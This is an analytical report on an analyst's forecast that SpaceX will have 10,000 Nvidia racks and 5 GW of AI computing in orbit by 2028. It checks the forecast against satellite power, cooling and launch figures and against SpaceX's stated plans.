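# Jeff Pu's forecast of 10,000 Nvidia racks and 5 GW of AI computing in orbit by 2028

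## The forecast in brief and the terms needed to read it

On 10 November 2026, Jeff Pu, an analyst at the Chinese brokerage GF Securities, forecast that the rocket company SpaceX would have about 10,000 racks of AI computers in orbit by 2028, with a combined power of 5 gigawatts (GW). A rack is a cabinet of processors that works as one computer. In the forecast, each rack flies on its own satellite in Starmind, SpaceX's planned constellation of solar-powered satellites for AI computing. SpaceX has not announced a 5 GW target for orbit.

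Pu's 5 GW total is higher than his per-rack figures imply. He assigned each rack a peak of 350 to 400 kilowatts (kW) and an average of 280 kW, according to EconoTimes' *Jeff Pu's 5 GW SpaceX Orbital AI Forecast Exceeds Rack Calculations* (2026). At those figures, 10,000 racks come to 3.5 to 4 GW at peak, or 2.8 GW on average. A total of 5 GW would require 500 kW per rack. How serious the gap is depends partly on what the 5 GW was meant to measure, because "capacity" is used for several different quantities in this field and they are easily confused.

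### What a data center satellite consists of

The rack in Pu's forecast is reportedly named Kessel. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX develops its own 'Kessel' rack-scale system featuring 72 Nvidia Rubin GPUs* describes it as SpaceX's custom version of the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack that the chip company Nvidia makes for use on the ground. Both racks combine 72 Rubin GPUs (graphics processors, which do most of the arithmetic in AI) with 36 Vera CPUs (general-purpose processors).

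SpaceX has to build replacements for the power company, cooling plant and building that support such a rack on the ground. Its first design for a Starmind satellite, AI1, dates from June 2026. TechSpot (2026) describes it as one server rack surrounded by solar arrays, radiators, communications, propulsion and shielding.

The solar array is most of what an observer would see. AI1's wings span 70 meters, slightly more than those of a Boeing 747-8. Quartz (2026) reports that the panels of the June design produce 150 kW in total and 250 watts per square meter, which implies 600 square meters of panel. They power a computer that draws 120 kW on average and 150 kW at peak. A GB300, the Nvidia rack of the generation before Vera Rubin, draws a similar amount on the ground, about 140 kW.

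Nearly all the electricity that a computer draws turns into heat. On the ground, moving air and water carry the heat away, but a satellite in a vacuum can lose heat only by radiating it as infrared light. AI1 would pump liquid through as much as 110 square meters of fold-out radiator, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft spans wider than a Boeing*. The two-sided panels shed 1,400 watts per square meter, according to *上市前夜，马斯克详解"太空数据中心方案"*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. At that rate, the full 110 square meters would shed 154 kW, just enough for the computer at full power. The comparable system on the International Space Station sheds about 70 kW from 422 square meters, so each square meter of AI1's radiator would have to shed roughly eight times as much heat. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026)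 considers cooling easier to solve than people commonly assume, and puts the radiators at only 2 to 5% of total cost. It adds that nobody has yet deployed radiators of this performance at the scale an orbital data center would need.

Laser links replace fiber-optic cables, connecting the satellites to one another and to Starlink, SpaceX's existing internet constellation, which sends the results down to Earth. Forethought expects the limited bandwidth between satellites to restrict them, at least early on, to inference, which means running AI models that have already been trained.

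### Why a company would want computers in orbit

The main reason to put AI computing in orbit is electricity. SpaceX plans to use a sun-synchronous orbit, a path over the poles whose plane turns with the seasons to keep the same angle to the Sun. A satellite in such an orbit that follows the line between day and night gets almost constant sunlight, with no clouds or atmosphere in the way. Forethought estimates that a solar panel there yields three to five times the energy of the same panel at a good site on the ground. SpaceX's finance chief, Brett Johnsen, put it at about five times in an interview reported by 张 in *IPO前夜，SpaceX CFO详解"五位一体超级闭环"*. SpaceX's *STARMIND* page also says that computing in orbit would cut the power used for cooling by an order of magnitude, because a satellite needs no chillers or cooling towers.

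On the ground, new data centers can wait years for a grid connection, and their owners have begun to supply their own power. SpaceX, for example, wants 4 GW of fuel cells for a single planned data center in Texas, according to *SpaceX Seeks Texas Air Permit for Fuel Cells to Power Planned Starbase* (Walton, 2026).

The Texas plan shows how hard power is to get, but also that a determined company may be able to get gigawatts of it on Earth. Forethought also argues that operators can go off the grid with gas, solar panels and batteries if they accept a higher cost. Whether orbit is cheaper then depends on the price of a launch. In Forethought's model, 1 GW of computing over five years costs $37.6 billion on the grid. In orbit it costs $48.2 billion if a launch costs $250 per kilogram, and $35 billion at $100 per kilogram. The price in early 2026 was roughly $1,500 per kilogram. A large enough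 fall in price depends on Starship, the large rocket that SpaceX intends to make fully reusable.

The main bottleneck may also be chips rather than power. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that models the chip and data center industries, treats the world's chipmaking capacity as a limit that could apply well into the future. Moving data centers to orbit would not ease that limit, because satellites need the same chips.

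### What a gigawatt of computing is

A watt measures the rate of energy use, and a gigawatt is a billion watts, or a million kilowatts. The industry measures computing capacity in gigawatts because a site's power supply limits how many chips it can run, and because the supply stays in place when the owner replaces the chips. Companies also price computing by power. SemiAnalysis estimates that OpenAI pays Microsoft about $14 million per megawatt (a thousandth of a gigawatt) per year for much of its capacity. Forethought puts the cost of the computing hardware alone at $25.6 billion per gigawatt.

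How much calculation a gigawatt supports, and how many racks it powers, depend on the hardware. Newer chips do more calculation per watt, and some racks draw more power than others. In June 2026, 叶 divided 1 GW by 135 kW, the power of a GB300 rack, in *SpaceX明年要部署1GW太空算力* and got about 7,400 racks. On Pu's figures, each Kessel rack would draw far more power, so a gigawatt would supply fewer of them.

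| Power per rack | Racks in 1 GW | GPUs in 1 GW (72 per rack) |
|---|---|---|
| 135 kW (GB300) | 7,400 | 533,000 |
| 280 kW (Pu's average) | 3,570 | 257,000 |
| 350 kW (Pu's peak, low end) | 2,860 | 206,000 |
| 400 kW (Pu's peak, high end) | 2,500 | 180,000 |
| 500 kW (5 GW divided by 10,000) | 2,000 | 144,000 |

A target for computing on the ground gives a rough check. *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*, an article in The Decoder, concerns a target of close to 10 GW, which works out to a little over 200,000 GPUs per gigawatt. That is near the figure in the 350 kW row, though the total for a ground site can include power for cooling and other equipment. Pu's 10,000 racks would hold 720,000 GPUs regardless of how much power they used, and for some purposes the GPU count is more useful than the power figure.

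**Peak power** is the most a rack or satellite can draw at one moment, and **average power** is what it draws over time in normal work. A thousand satellites of the June design would have a combined peak of 150 megawatts (MW) and an average of 120 MW. The constellation would reach its combined peak only if every satellite drew its peak power at the same moment. Engineers size wiring and radiators for the peak, but the average is a better guide to the computers' yearly electricity use.

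**The computer and the solar array.** A satellite's solar array powers its pumps, lasers and thrusters and charges its batteries as well as running the computer, so the array's power rating differs from the computer's. The difference grew in October 2026, when Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said that each AI1 would carry more than 250 kW of solar panels (Jin, 2026, *Каждый спутник Star Mind от Маска получит панели мощностью свыше 250 кВт*). Jin puts the computer's peak draw at about 250 kW, with help from batteries, and its average at 160 to 210 kW. A thousand of these satellites would therefore count as more than 250 MW by panel rating, or 160 to 210 MW by the computers' average draw.

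**Capacity in orbit** is the total power of the computing satellites working in space on a given date. An **annualized rate** is the capacity a company would add in a year at its current pace of launches. Suppose that SpaceX launched its first 556 satellites in December 2027, at 150 kW each. It would have 83 MW in orbit, but its annualized rate would be twelve times that, or 1 GW. Musk's 1 GW target for the end of 2027 is an annualized rate, so it can't be compared directly with Pu's 5 GW, which is capacity in orbit.

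### Racks ordered, built, launched and working

Readers need to distinguish four counts of racks: those SpaceX has ordered, those its suppliers have built, those rockets have launched, and those working in orbit. Each count is normally smaller than the one before it, and the differences can be large. News reports often treat racks on order as if they were already working in orbit.

The research newsletter FUNDA, for example, reported that SpaceX had ordered 6,000 racks for 2027, an order that EconoTimes describes as unverified. FUNDA expects the manufacturer to finish production in December 2027. At an average of 175 kW per satellite, the whole batch would come to 1.05 GW if SpaceX deployed it. But FUNDA also calls about 1 GW operating in orbit by the end of 2028 an optimistic case. Even in that case, nearly all of the racks would be operating only by a year after production ends.

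Some of the racks may be meant for use on the ground. Musk has said that SpaceX will use the same form of computer there, according to New Project Media's *Musk says SpaceX targeting 20 GW of AI power and cooling infrastructure*, and Tom's Hardware also reports that Kessel is for use both in orbit and on the ground. An order for Kessel racks is therefore weak evidence about computing in orbit unless the buyer has said where they are going.

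The number of racks launched also differs from the number working, because nobody can visit a satellite to replace a dead chip. Forethought assumes that an orbital data center loses about 9% of its computing each year to chip failures, radiation and mechanical faults. At that rate, 10,000 racks that reached orbit on the same day would do the work of about 9,100 a year later. Some of the loss would be in satellites that otherwise still worked, so a count of working satellites would slightly overstate the available computing.

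In this report, "by 2028" means by 31 December 2028, which gives Pu's forecast a year longer than the other possible reading, by 1 January. Pu expects suppliers to increase output from the second half of 2027 into 2028, which makes little sense if all 10,000 racks must be in orbit by the start of 2028. According to its own page, SpaceX could start mass-producing the satellites "as soon as late 2027".

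### What a supply-chain estimate is

Brokerages earn money when investors trade, and their analysts write research for those investors. Many electronics analysts specialize in the supply chain, meaning the companies that make the boards, lasers, cooling parts and finished racks for a better-known customer. The customer rarely publishes its orders, so analysts try to infer them from conversations with suppliers, the monthly sales figures that companies listed in Taiwan must publish, and what is known of factory capacity. They then multiply the estimated number of units by the parts, price or power per unit.

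叶 calculates 7,400 racks per gigawatt from SpaceX's stated goal of a 1 GW annual rate, assuming one GB300 per satellite. The article then names the companies that would profit: Hon Hai, Quanta and Wistron, which assemble servers, and Coherent and Lumentum, which make laser components. The calculation estimates what suppliers would sell if SpaceX met its goal, but doesn't test whether it will.

Estimates of this kind can be good at detecting a change in orders before the customer announces it, but they are less reliable about what happens after delivery. A supplier knows what it has been asked to make, and perhaps for which month, but it may not know whether a rack is going to Texas or to orbit. Customers also sometimes order more than they need when parts are scarce, and an error in any one input carries into the total. Investors can tolerate much of this uncertainty because an assembler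 books its revenue when it ships the rack, whether or not a Starship is ready to launch it.

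## January to early November 2026: SpaceX's own plans, and how 5 GW compares with them

SpaceX doesn't publish its rack orders, but during 2026 it described in several places how much computing it hopes to put in orbit, and when. The company's stock-market filing has a late date for the first satellites and no schedule after that, while Musk has given early dates and very large amounts. Neither has a 5 GW target for orbit, so Pu's forecast can't be compared directly with SpaceX's plans.

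### The license application and the prospectus

On 30 January 2026 SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that licenses satellites, for permission to operate up to one million satellites as an orbital data center. They would fly at 500 to 2,000 kilometers, some in sun-synchronous orbits and others in orbits tilted 30 degrees to the equator, according to ISS Tracker's *SpaceX files plans for million-satellite orbital data center constellation*. SpaceX calls the system a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", one that can use all the energy of its star, in a passage quoted in the FCC's notice inviting public comment (FCC, 2026).

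The one million satellites in SpaceX's application are a maximum and don't imply a deployment schedule. Pu's 10,000 satellites would be 1% of that number. At the June design's peak of 150 kW each, one million satellites would total 150 GW. The FCC's notice only opened the application to comment and did not authorize SpaceX to operate any of the satellites.

At Davos in January, Musk called AI in space a "no-brainer" that was achievable within two to three years, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX’s IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work*. Three years from then is almost exactly the end of Pu's forecast period, but the remark is too vague to count as a target.

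SpaceX is more careful in its prospectus, the document a company must give investors before selling shares to the public. A draft from the spring warned that orbital computing involves "unproven technologies" and "may not achieve commercial viability", as The Star's *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) reported in April. The 3 June version, SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), keeps the warning and says the company expects to begin deploying its AI satellites "as early as 2028".

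SpaceX also has a long-term goal of launching 100 GW of computing per year. It calculates that this would take about a million metric tons of cargo a year and thousands of launches, assuming 100 kW of computing per metric ton of satellite. In its prospectus, SpaceX gives no year for reaching that rate and warns that the timeline may be "difficult or impossible to determine".

The warning in the prospectus is weak evidence on its own that SpaceX's engineers expect trouble. US securities law requires companies to list their risks, and The Star notes that listing a risk also protects a company from later lawsuits. The same passage also covers a lunar economy and transport to Mars. The date seems more informative, because SpaceX had a strong commercial reason to show investors an early one, and "as early as 2028" is the earliest it was willing to put in a document for which it is legally liable.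 If launches start in 2028, all 10,000 of Pu's satellites would have to go up within twelve months of the first one to meet his forecast.

SpaceX does argue in its prospectus that it is unusually well placed to try. It says its work on Starlink has already solved the hardest part of the problem, which is building satellites in large numbers, linking them by laser and keeping them from colliding. The argument has some merit, but Starlink is also a useful guide to how quickly SpaceX can build a fleet. The company launched the first Starlink satellites in 2019 and had about 9,600 in orbit on 31 March 2026. To meet Pu's forecast, it would have to launch a slightly larger fleet, of larger satellites, in one or two years.

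### The June presentation

Within a week of that filing, SpaceX posted a video with a much faster schedule. In it, Musk and Ian Dahl, the company's director of satellite engineering, presented AI1. The video came out during the roadshow, when a company courts investors before its shares go on sale, according to 智东西's *史上最大IPO前夜，马斯克把自己的太空算力蓝图公开了* (2026), which includes a Chinese translation of the talk.

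Dahl described AI1 as a first draft. He called its peak power of 150 kW a reasonable starting point, and based the continuous figure of 120 kW on experience at xAI, the AI company that SpaceX bought in February. Musk said that a GB300 rack can peak at about 140 kW but is hard to keep there for long. He thought AI1 would be easier to design than a Starlink satellite, because it is mostly solar cells and radiators and has none of Starlink's complicated antennas.

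Musk also expected later satellites to be more powerful. The June version's panels produce 250 watts per square meter, and he thought later panels could exceed 550. With the same 600 square meters of panels, a satellite would then produce more than 330 kW.

The schedule in 智东西's summary is about 1 GW by the end of 2027, 10 GW in about two and a half years and 100 GW in about three and a half. Counted from June 2026, the last two dates fall at the ends of 2028 and 2029. The long-term target is 1,000 GW, about twice the average electrical output of the United States.

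Is this capacity in orbit, or an annualized rate? The translation is inconsistent. Its opening paragraph describes the 1 GW as annual, but its list of main points refers only to a "scale" of 1 GW, with nothing about a year. Other evidence favors the annualized rate:

- The prospectus describes the 100 GW goal as an amount per year. So did Johnsen, the finance chief, in the interview that 张 reported.
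- In the same video, Musk said that SpaceX planned to raise the cargo it launches from about 2,500 tons a year to around a million within three years. At the prospectus's 100 kW per ton, a million tons carries 100 GW. The two targets match in size, and nearly in date, if the 100 GW is also a yearly amount.
- Musk expected the production of solar panels and AI satellites to reach a reasonable scale by the end of 2027. That would be a good time to reach a pace of 1 GW a year, but rather early to have launched a whole gigawatt.

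The 10 GW figure matters most for Pu's forecast, but the evidence for it is the weakest. It has no label, and the reason to read it as a rate is that it falls between two numbers on the same scale that probably are rates. That seems good enough to rely on, but reporting "10 GW in orbit by 2028" as SpaceX's target goes beyond what the company has clearly said.

叶's estimate of about 7,400 GB300 racks is based on this schedule's rate of 1 GW a year. AI1's own figures give a similar range, from about 6,700 satellites a year by peak power to 8,300 by average power. These are all annual rates, equal to roughly 600 racks a month at the end of 2027.

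Even as a rate, it looks hard to reach in time. Johnsen told his interviewer that SpaceX could demonstrate orbital computing as early as 2027, and 张 quotes him calling gigawatts per year a very big challenge, mainly because of the scale. He said his engineers kept telling him to make clear how much work was left. A demonstration in 2027 fits the prospectus, which has deployment starting in 2028, but is hard to square with 600 satellites a month by December 2027. According to SpaceX's Starmind page, mass production starts "as soon as late 2027", so the factory would have to run at close to full speed from its first weeks to meet that target.

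### What changed between August and October

SpaceX held its first earnings call as a public company on 4 August. Musk said a Starmind satellite would essentially be a Vera Rubin NVL72 optimized for space and that launches should begin in 2027, according to the Chinese transcript *SpaceX首次财报电话会议万字实录* (瓦砾村夫, 2026). *SpaceX's revenue rises as its once-soaring stock price drifts back to Earth* (Michigan Public, 2026) and *Elon Musk says SpaceX will exclusively use Nvidia GPUs* (Shilov, 2026), both in English, also give 2027 for the first launches.

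In June the comparison had been with the GB300, but SpaceX now intended to fly the next generation. The first launch had also moved up to 2027, from "as early as 2028" in the prospectus.

Johnsen repeated the new date at a Goldman Sachs conference on 10 September (Griessel, 2026, *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner*). He had been guarded in June, so his repeating it makes a first launch in 2027 more credible than Musk's word alone would.

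A single satellite launched in December 2027 would count as a first launch that year, though, and Musk gave no number of satellites or gigawatts for 2027 in his opening remarks in August. SpaceX would also use the racks on the ground, where Musk expected them to be cheaper than the normal NVL72, so it can order them without being sure when the satellites will be ready.

Computing in orbit seems to have received less attention on the 20 October call. *SpaceX越来越像一家AI算力公司* (黄, 2026) picks out four highlights, none of which is a target for Starmind: a revenue forecast, a possible merger with Tesla, the data centers on the ground, and new plans for launching Starship.

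The Starship plans still matter for the forecast. Musk now aimed for one launch a week in the first half of 2027 and two a week in the second half. According to 瓦砾村夫's summary, the outlook in August, eleven weeks earlier, had been at least one launch a day in about a year, or at least seven a week in the second half of 2027.

The current version of Starship has a design payload of 100 tons, so two launches a week would lift about 10,400 tons a year. If the satellites reached the 100 kW per ton in the prospectus, that would be 1.04 GW, almost exactly the June target. But meeting the target would take nearly every flight, and SpaceX also needs Starship for its new Starlink satellites. On the same assumptions, the next step in the June schedule, a rate of 10 GW a year by the end of 2028, would take about 19 launches a week. The June schedule for computing seems to match the August outlook for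 launches, which SpaceX has since lowered.

The satellite kept growing, and in October Jin gave its computer's peak draw as about 250 kW. This makes 叶's figure of 7,400 racks out of date. At 250 kW each, 1 GW a year takes only 4,000 satellites a year, or about 4,800 to 6,250 using Jin's average draw. More powerful satellites let a factory reach a target in gigawatts with fewer units, but they don't necessarily make the target easier to launch, because larger panels and radiators add weight.

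### Where 5 GW falls on SpaceX's schedule

Pu forecasts 5 GW of capacity in orbit at the end of 2028. SpaceX's June schedule lists 10 GW for that date. If the 10 GW were also capacity in orbit, Pu would be forecasting that SpaceX reaches half its target, a fairly ordinary shortfall to expect for one of Musk's targets.

If the 10 GW is an annualized rate, as seems more likely, the comparison changes, because the total to compare is everything launched while SpaceX builds up to that rate. SpaceX has published no month-by-month plan, so the illustration below depends on an assumed launch curve.

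Suppose that the rate is 1 GW a year at the start of 2028 and 10 GW a year at the end, and that it grows by the same percentage every month. After a fraction *t* of the year, the rate is 10^*t* GW per year. The amount launched during 2028 is the area under that curve:

(10 − 1) / ln 10 = 9 / 2.303 ≈ 3.9 GW

Extending the same curve back through 2027 adds about 0.4 GW, bringing the total to 4.3 GW. Pu's 5 GW is about 15% higher. If the launch rate instead rose in a straight line during 2028, SpaceX would launch 5.5 GW that year, and Pu's figure would be slightly lower than SpaceX's. Either way, 5 GW is close to what SpaceX would have in orbit if it kept to the June schedule, which suggests that Pu allowed for hardly any delay.

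That is a serious problem, because steep growth makes the total very sensitive to timing. On the curve above, nearly half of 2028's launches take place in the last three months of the year. The table shows the effect of moving the whole curve later without changing its shape.

| Delay against the June schedule | Annualized rate at the end of 2028 | Total launched by then |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 GW | 4.3 GW |
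| 3 months | 5.6 GW | 2.4 GW |
| 6 months | 3.2 GW | 1.4 GW |
| 12 months | 1 GW | 0.4 GW |

A six-month delay removes about two thirds of the total, and such a delay would not be unusual for a new rocket carrying a new kind of satellite. FUNDA's optimistic case, about 1 GW operating by the end of 2028, corresponds to a delay of about eight months. If the first launches slipped from 2027 into 2028, as the prospectus would allow, and everything after them slipped by a year, SpaceX would have less than a tenth of Pu's 5 GW.

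The curve is arbitrary, and a faster start with slower growth later would make the total less sensitive to delay. But the tenfold growth per year comes from SpaceX's own schedule, and any path that grows tenfold in a year will have most of its launches near the end.

Pu's forecast looks less ambitious in racks than in gigawatts. Launching 4.3 GW would take about 29,000 satellites of the June design by peak power, or about 17,000 at 250 kW. Pu forecasts 10,000 racks, and reaches a similar total only because he assumes much more power per rack. On 叶's figure, if SpaceX reached a pace of 7,400 racks a year at the end of 2027 and never sped up, it would launch about three quarters of Pu's number in 2028. So if SpaceX did reach that pace by the end of 2027, it could fall well short of the growth planned for 2028 and still launch 10,000 racks, but not 5 GW.

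### SpaceX's capacity on the ground

SpaceX has built AI computing quickly, but so far only on Earth. Its June prospectus put the two Colossus sites, around Memphis, at about 1.0 GW. By 30 September the company had 1.7 GW of nameplate (rated maximum) capacity, according to 黄. That was up from 1.4 GW three months earlier and 0.6 GW a year earlier.

The targets for the ground have been rising. In August Musk expected more than 2 GW by the end of 2026, and in October he expected 2.5 to 3 GW. The numbers for 2027 are harder to follow, because they don't all measure the same thing:

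| Date of statement | Who made it | Figure for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August | Musk | Total online by year's end closer to 10 GW than to 5 |
| 10 September | Johnsen | 5 to 10 GW of data centers |
| 20 October | Musk | About 10 GW added during the year |
| 3 November | SemiAnalysis, on SpaceX's estimate | About 13 GW |

The October figure comes from EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX Could Add About 10 Gigawatts of Ground AI Capacity* (2026), and the November figure from Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel's *Elon Is Doing It Again* (2026). The two may well describe the same plan, since SpaceX would end 2027 with about 13 GW if it started the year with 2.5 to 3 GW and added 10. The plan grew between August and October, because Musk's earlier figure of nearly 10 GW was for total capacity.

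Knuhtsen and colleagues consider 13 GW possible. By early November they had found 3.6 GW under construction and identified more than 9 GW of capacity in all. They compare 13 GW to everything Google has built since 1999, which gives some idea of how unprecedented the plan for computing on the ground already is.

Pu's 5 GW in orbit would be about three times SpaceX's total ground capacity at the end of September. In the year to that date, the company added 1.1 GW on the ground, in ordinary buildings and with racks that other customers also use. To meet the forecast, it would have to start with no capacity in orbit and add several times that amount in a little over a year.

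On the other hand, if SpaceX does add 10 GW on the ground in 2027, a shortage of racks may not stop it from putting 5 GW in orbit, which would be half of one year's ground construction. Musk said in October that power, cooling and other infrastructure had replaced chips as the tightest limits on AI, which is a reason to go to space. But SemiAnalysis has already found more than 8 GW of power under Musk's control for the ground sites, so SpaceX could miss its Starmind dates by a year and still be growing very fast.

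The two plans would also compete for money. At Forethought's estimate of $35 billion to $48 billion per gigawatt, 5 GW in orbit would cost roughly $175 billion to $240 billion over five years. SpaceX spent $48 billion on capital projects across all its businesses in the first nine months of 2026, and its June share sale was expected to raise about $74 billion after costs. Musk expects annualized revenue of $500 billion to $1 trillion by the end of 2027, which would easily pay for both plans, but revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $14.6 billion, or about $58 billion a year.

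## 10 November 2026: what Pu predicted and what he assumed

Pu published his forecast in a post on 10 November, three weeks after the earnings call on which Musk set new launch targets for Starship. Besides the 10,000 racks and the 5 GW total, he stated his assumptions about the rack, its cooling, the suppliers' schedule and the number of Starship flights. These are easier to check than the total because SpaceX and Nvidia had already made statements about several of them.

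### Where the details come from

The details of the post are all second-hand, from press accounts. The closest account, which EconoTimes published the next morning, covers the number of racks, the power of each rack, the cooling, the suppliers and the launches. The power of each GPU and the reason for the rack's flat shape come from *SpaceX Starmind sateliti* (2026), by the Serbian technology site Štreberi, and are less certain than the rest.

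Both accounts present the 5 GW as a possibility, and neither gives a probability. EconoTimes calls it SpaceX's "potential" capacity, and Štreberi describes it as a level that SpaceX could reach. Pu may have meant 5 GW as the result if everything goes to plan, which would explain why his total is so close to what SpaceX's own June schedule would produce.

EconoTimes also doesn't explain where the figure of 10,000 racks came from, and the number doesn't follow from the other assumptions. The launch assumption, for example, stops at the end of 2027, although most of the racks would have to fly in 2028. An analyst who follows suppliers would most naturally get such a number from their planned output. If Pu did, his 10,000 is an estimate of racks built, and he has assumed that SpaceX will launch them all.

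### Who Pu is

Pu covers technology hardware for GF Securities, and previously did so at Haitong International Securities. Outside the investment business he is best known for iPhone forecasts, which he bases on information about Apple's suppliers. Some have been right and some wrong. In 2024 he correctly predicted that both iPhone 17 Pro models would have 12 gigabytes of memory, but wrongly predicted that the larger one would have a narrower cutout at the top of its screen.

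Two examples are far too few to give a success rate, and EconoTimes gives no record of his earlier forecasts. Phone forecasts are also a poor test of this one, because Apple releases new iPhones every year and nobody doubts that it can deliver them once they are made. Pu's experience is a reason to take his view of the rack and the suppliers seriously, but it is much weaker evidence of how many satellites SpaceX can launch.

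### The assumptions, and what the companies had confirmed

| Pu's assumption | What SpaceX or Nvidia had said by 10 November |
|---|---|
| 72 Rubin GPUs per rack | Both had confirmed it in substance |
| About 4,000 W per GPU | No figure from either company |
| 350 to 400 kW peak and 280 kW average per rack | Not confirmed; the AI1 satellite was less powerful |
| Flat rack, 9 units high | Musk had reportedly confirmed design work on it |
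| Liquid loop and outside radiators | SpaceX had presented such a system in June |
| Suppliers raise output from the second half of 2027 into 2028 | Not confirmed, but consistent with both companies' dates |
| Four working Starship pads by the end of 2027 | Not a SpaceX commitment |
| Two Starship launches a week in the second half of 2027 | Musk's own target since 20 October |

The number of GPUs was the safest assumption. New Project Media reported that Musk had described the Starmind computer in August as an NVL72 optimized for orbit. ServerNews' *SpaceX и NVIDIA разрабатывают вариант Vera Rubin NVL72 специально для космоса* (2026) reports that Nvidia said later that month that the space version would reach orbit in the fourth quarter of 2027 and that the partners planned to scale up in 2028. That schedule leaves at most three months of 2027 for launches, so nearly all of Pu's 10,000 racks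 would have to go up in 2028.

The 4,000 W figure for each GPU is its thermal design power, the heat that a cooling system must be able to remove from the chip during sustained heavy work. At that level, the 72 GPUs alone would use 288 kW, slightly more than Pu's average for the whole rack.

It is a high figure. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Kyber Galaxy* (2026) rates the ground version of the rack at 156 to 227 kW. Even if the GPUs used all of that power, leaving none for the processors and switches, each would get only about 2,200 to 3,200 W. Pu therefore assumes that SpaceX will run its chips considerably harder in space than Nvidia's customers do on Earth. Nvidia gave no power figure for the space rack even when it announced Kyber Galaxy on 1 December.

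**The power of each rack.** Pu's average of 280 kW is at least a third above Jin's October figure of 160 to 210 kW for AI1's computer. His peak of 350 to 400 kW is also well above Jin's figure of about 250 kW. However, HardverFokusz.hu's *SpaceX: 5 gigawattos AI kapacitás az űrben 2028-ra* (2026), a short Hungarian article, says that later satellites could reach 400 kW, the top of Pu's range, but gives no date for them and no source for the figure.

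If Pu was thinking of those later satellites, his power figures are reasonable for each satellite but doubtful as an average for the fleet. If many of the early satellites were AI1 models at 200 kW, the fleet could average 280 kW across 10,000 racks only if later ones made up the difference. SpaceX would have to develop the more powerful model before it launched most of the fleet.

A rack unit is 4.445 centimeters high. Štreberi contrasts a standard data center cabinet of 48 units, about 2.1 meters, with a horizontal rack of 9 units, or 40 centimeters. According to its account of Pu's post, the rack has to be that low to stay stable during launch.

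The reasoning is sound because a rocket shakes its cargo sideways as well as along its length, and a tall, heavy cabinet acts as a lever on whatever holds its base. If the weight is spread evenly, the upright rack's center of mass is about 107 centimeters above its base and the flat rack's is about 20. The same sideways jolt would then exert less than a fifth of the turning force on the flat rack's mounts. Satellites with flat computers should also be easier to stack in the rocket, though the accounts of Pu's post give only stability as the reason.

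HardverFokusz.hu reports that Musk confirmed that SpaceX and Nvidia were modeling how horizontal, 9-unit NVL72 systems would run in space. This makes the layout one of the better-supported assumptions, although the companies had not necessarily chosen it. In December Nvidia announced a compact rack, which is about a third of the normal size according to *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth orbit* (Udinmwen, 2026).

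**Cooling.** Pu's liquid loop and outside radiators match what SpaceX had presented for AI1, so there was little doubt about the principle, but the radiator size is less certain. HardverFokusz.hu quotes a more recent Musk figure of 1,300 watts per square meter for aluminum radiators, slightly below the June design's 1,400. At that rate, a rack drawing 350 to 400 kW would need about 270 to 310 square meters of radiator, while the June design had at most 110 square meters. Pu's power assumption therefore requires a much larger satellite than the one SpaceX had shown, or radiators that run much hotter.

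Pu assumed that suppliers would raise output from the second half of 2027 into 2028. Neither company had announced when this would happen, but Pu's period fits what they had said about satellite production and first launches. It also fits FUNDA's expectation, reported by EconoTimes, that the manufacturer will complete new-product introduction in May 2027. In that phase a factory makes trial units and fixes problems before mass production. Pu and FUNDA may have spoken to some of the same suppliers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be. Still, Pu's specialty helps most with this assumption.

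**Launches.** Two launches a week for half a year would be about 52 flights, or one every two weeks from each of four working pads. EconoTimes correctly describes both figures as Pu's projections, not SpaceX commitments, but Musk had given the same weekly rate as a target on 20 October. Pu seems to have adopted SpaceX's launch schedule unchanged.

Permission to launch is unlikely to be the obstacle. By 1 December, about 145 Starship launches a year had approval or clearance, more than the 104 needed for two a week. But Canales (2026) reports in *Starmind: licensed, not proven* that Starship had reached orbit only twice by then.

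The companies had confirmed much of what Pu assumed about the kind of machine, but very little about the number of racks or the power of each one. Those two figures are Pu's own estimates, and his 5 GW total depends on both.

### The Kessel rack

SemiAnalysis posted a description of Kessel on X within a day of Pu's post. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home) gives the fullest account of that description in *曝SpaceX探索服务器机架层"去英伟达化"* (2026). The account supports Pu's claim that SpaceX is developing such a rack under that name, but it gives no power figure or number of racks for orbit, so it does little to support his 5 GW forecast.

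An ordinary Vera Rubin NVL72 holds nine switch trays and 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs and two CPUs. The switches pass data between the GPUs fast enough for all 72 to work on one AI model together. Every GPU needs fast connections to the switches, and in Nvidia's rack these run through blocks of copper cable.

Kessel keeps the 27 trays but replaces the cable blocks with one large circuit board in the middle of the rack. The trays plug into both sides of the board, back to back. The board is passive, meaning it has no chips and only carries signals between trays.

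The description of Kessel's insides doesn't mention the flat shape that Pu described, but it is compatible with that shape. If each tray is about one unit high, as in Nvidia's current racks, a single stack of 18 compute trays would be twice as tall as Pu's 9 units. Two stacks of nine would fit, and so would one stack of nine switch trays on the other side of the board. SpaceX may have chosen another arrangement, such as standing the trays on edge.

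SemiAnalysis calls the design a "mini Kyber". Kyber is a larger Nvidia rack that also uses a central board. The version SemiAnalysis described in March has 144 GPUs, twice as many as Kessel. Kyber Galaxy, which Nvidia announced in December, is a different product.

### Why SpaceX would remove the cables

Part of the appeal is easier assembly. Workers no longer have to install and test many high-speed cables, according to ServerNews' *SpaceX разрабатывает стоечную систему Kessel на базе NVIDIA VR200 NVL72* (2026), which is based on a Tom's Hardware report.

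A rigid board probably also survives a rocket launch better than cables do, because it has no loose wires and engineers can bolt it to the frame at many points. Several minutes of strong vibration can make cables rub against each other, bend at their ends or work loose from their connectors. No technician can push a loose connector back in once the rack is in orbit, and one bad connection may slow down the whole rack or cut off some of its GPUs.

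The trays still connect to the board through plugs, which have to survive the same vibration, and a large board can bend and crack if its frame isn't stiff enough. SpaceX would have to test the complete rack under launch conditions to find out how much the board helps.

Launch vibration also can't be the only reason for the design, because Nvidia chose a central board for Kyber, a ground-based rack. Kessel's board is therefore weak evidence that SpaceX developed the rack mainly for space.

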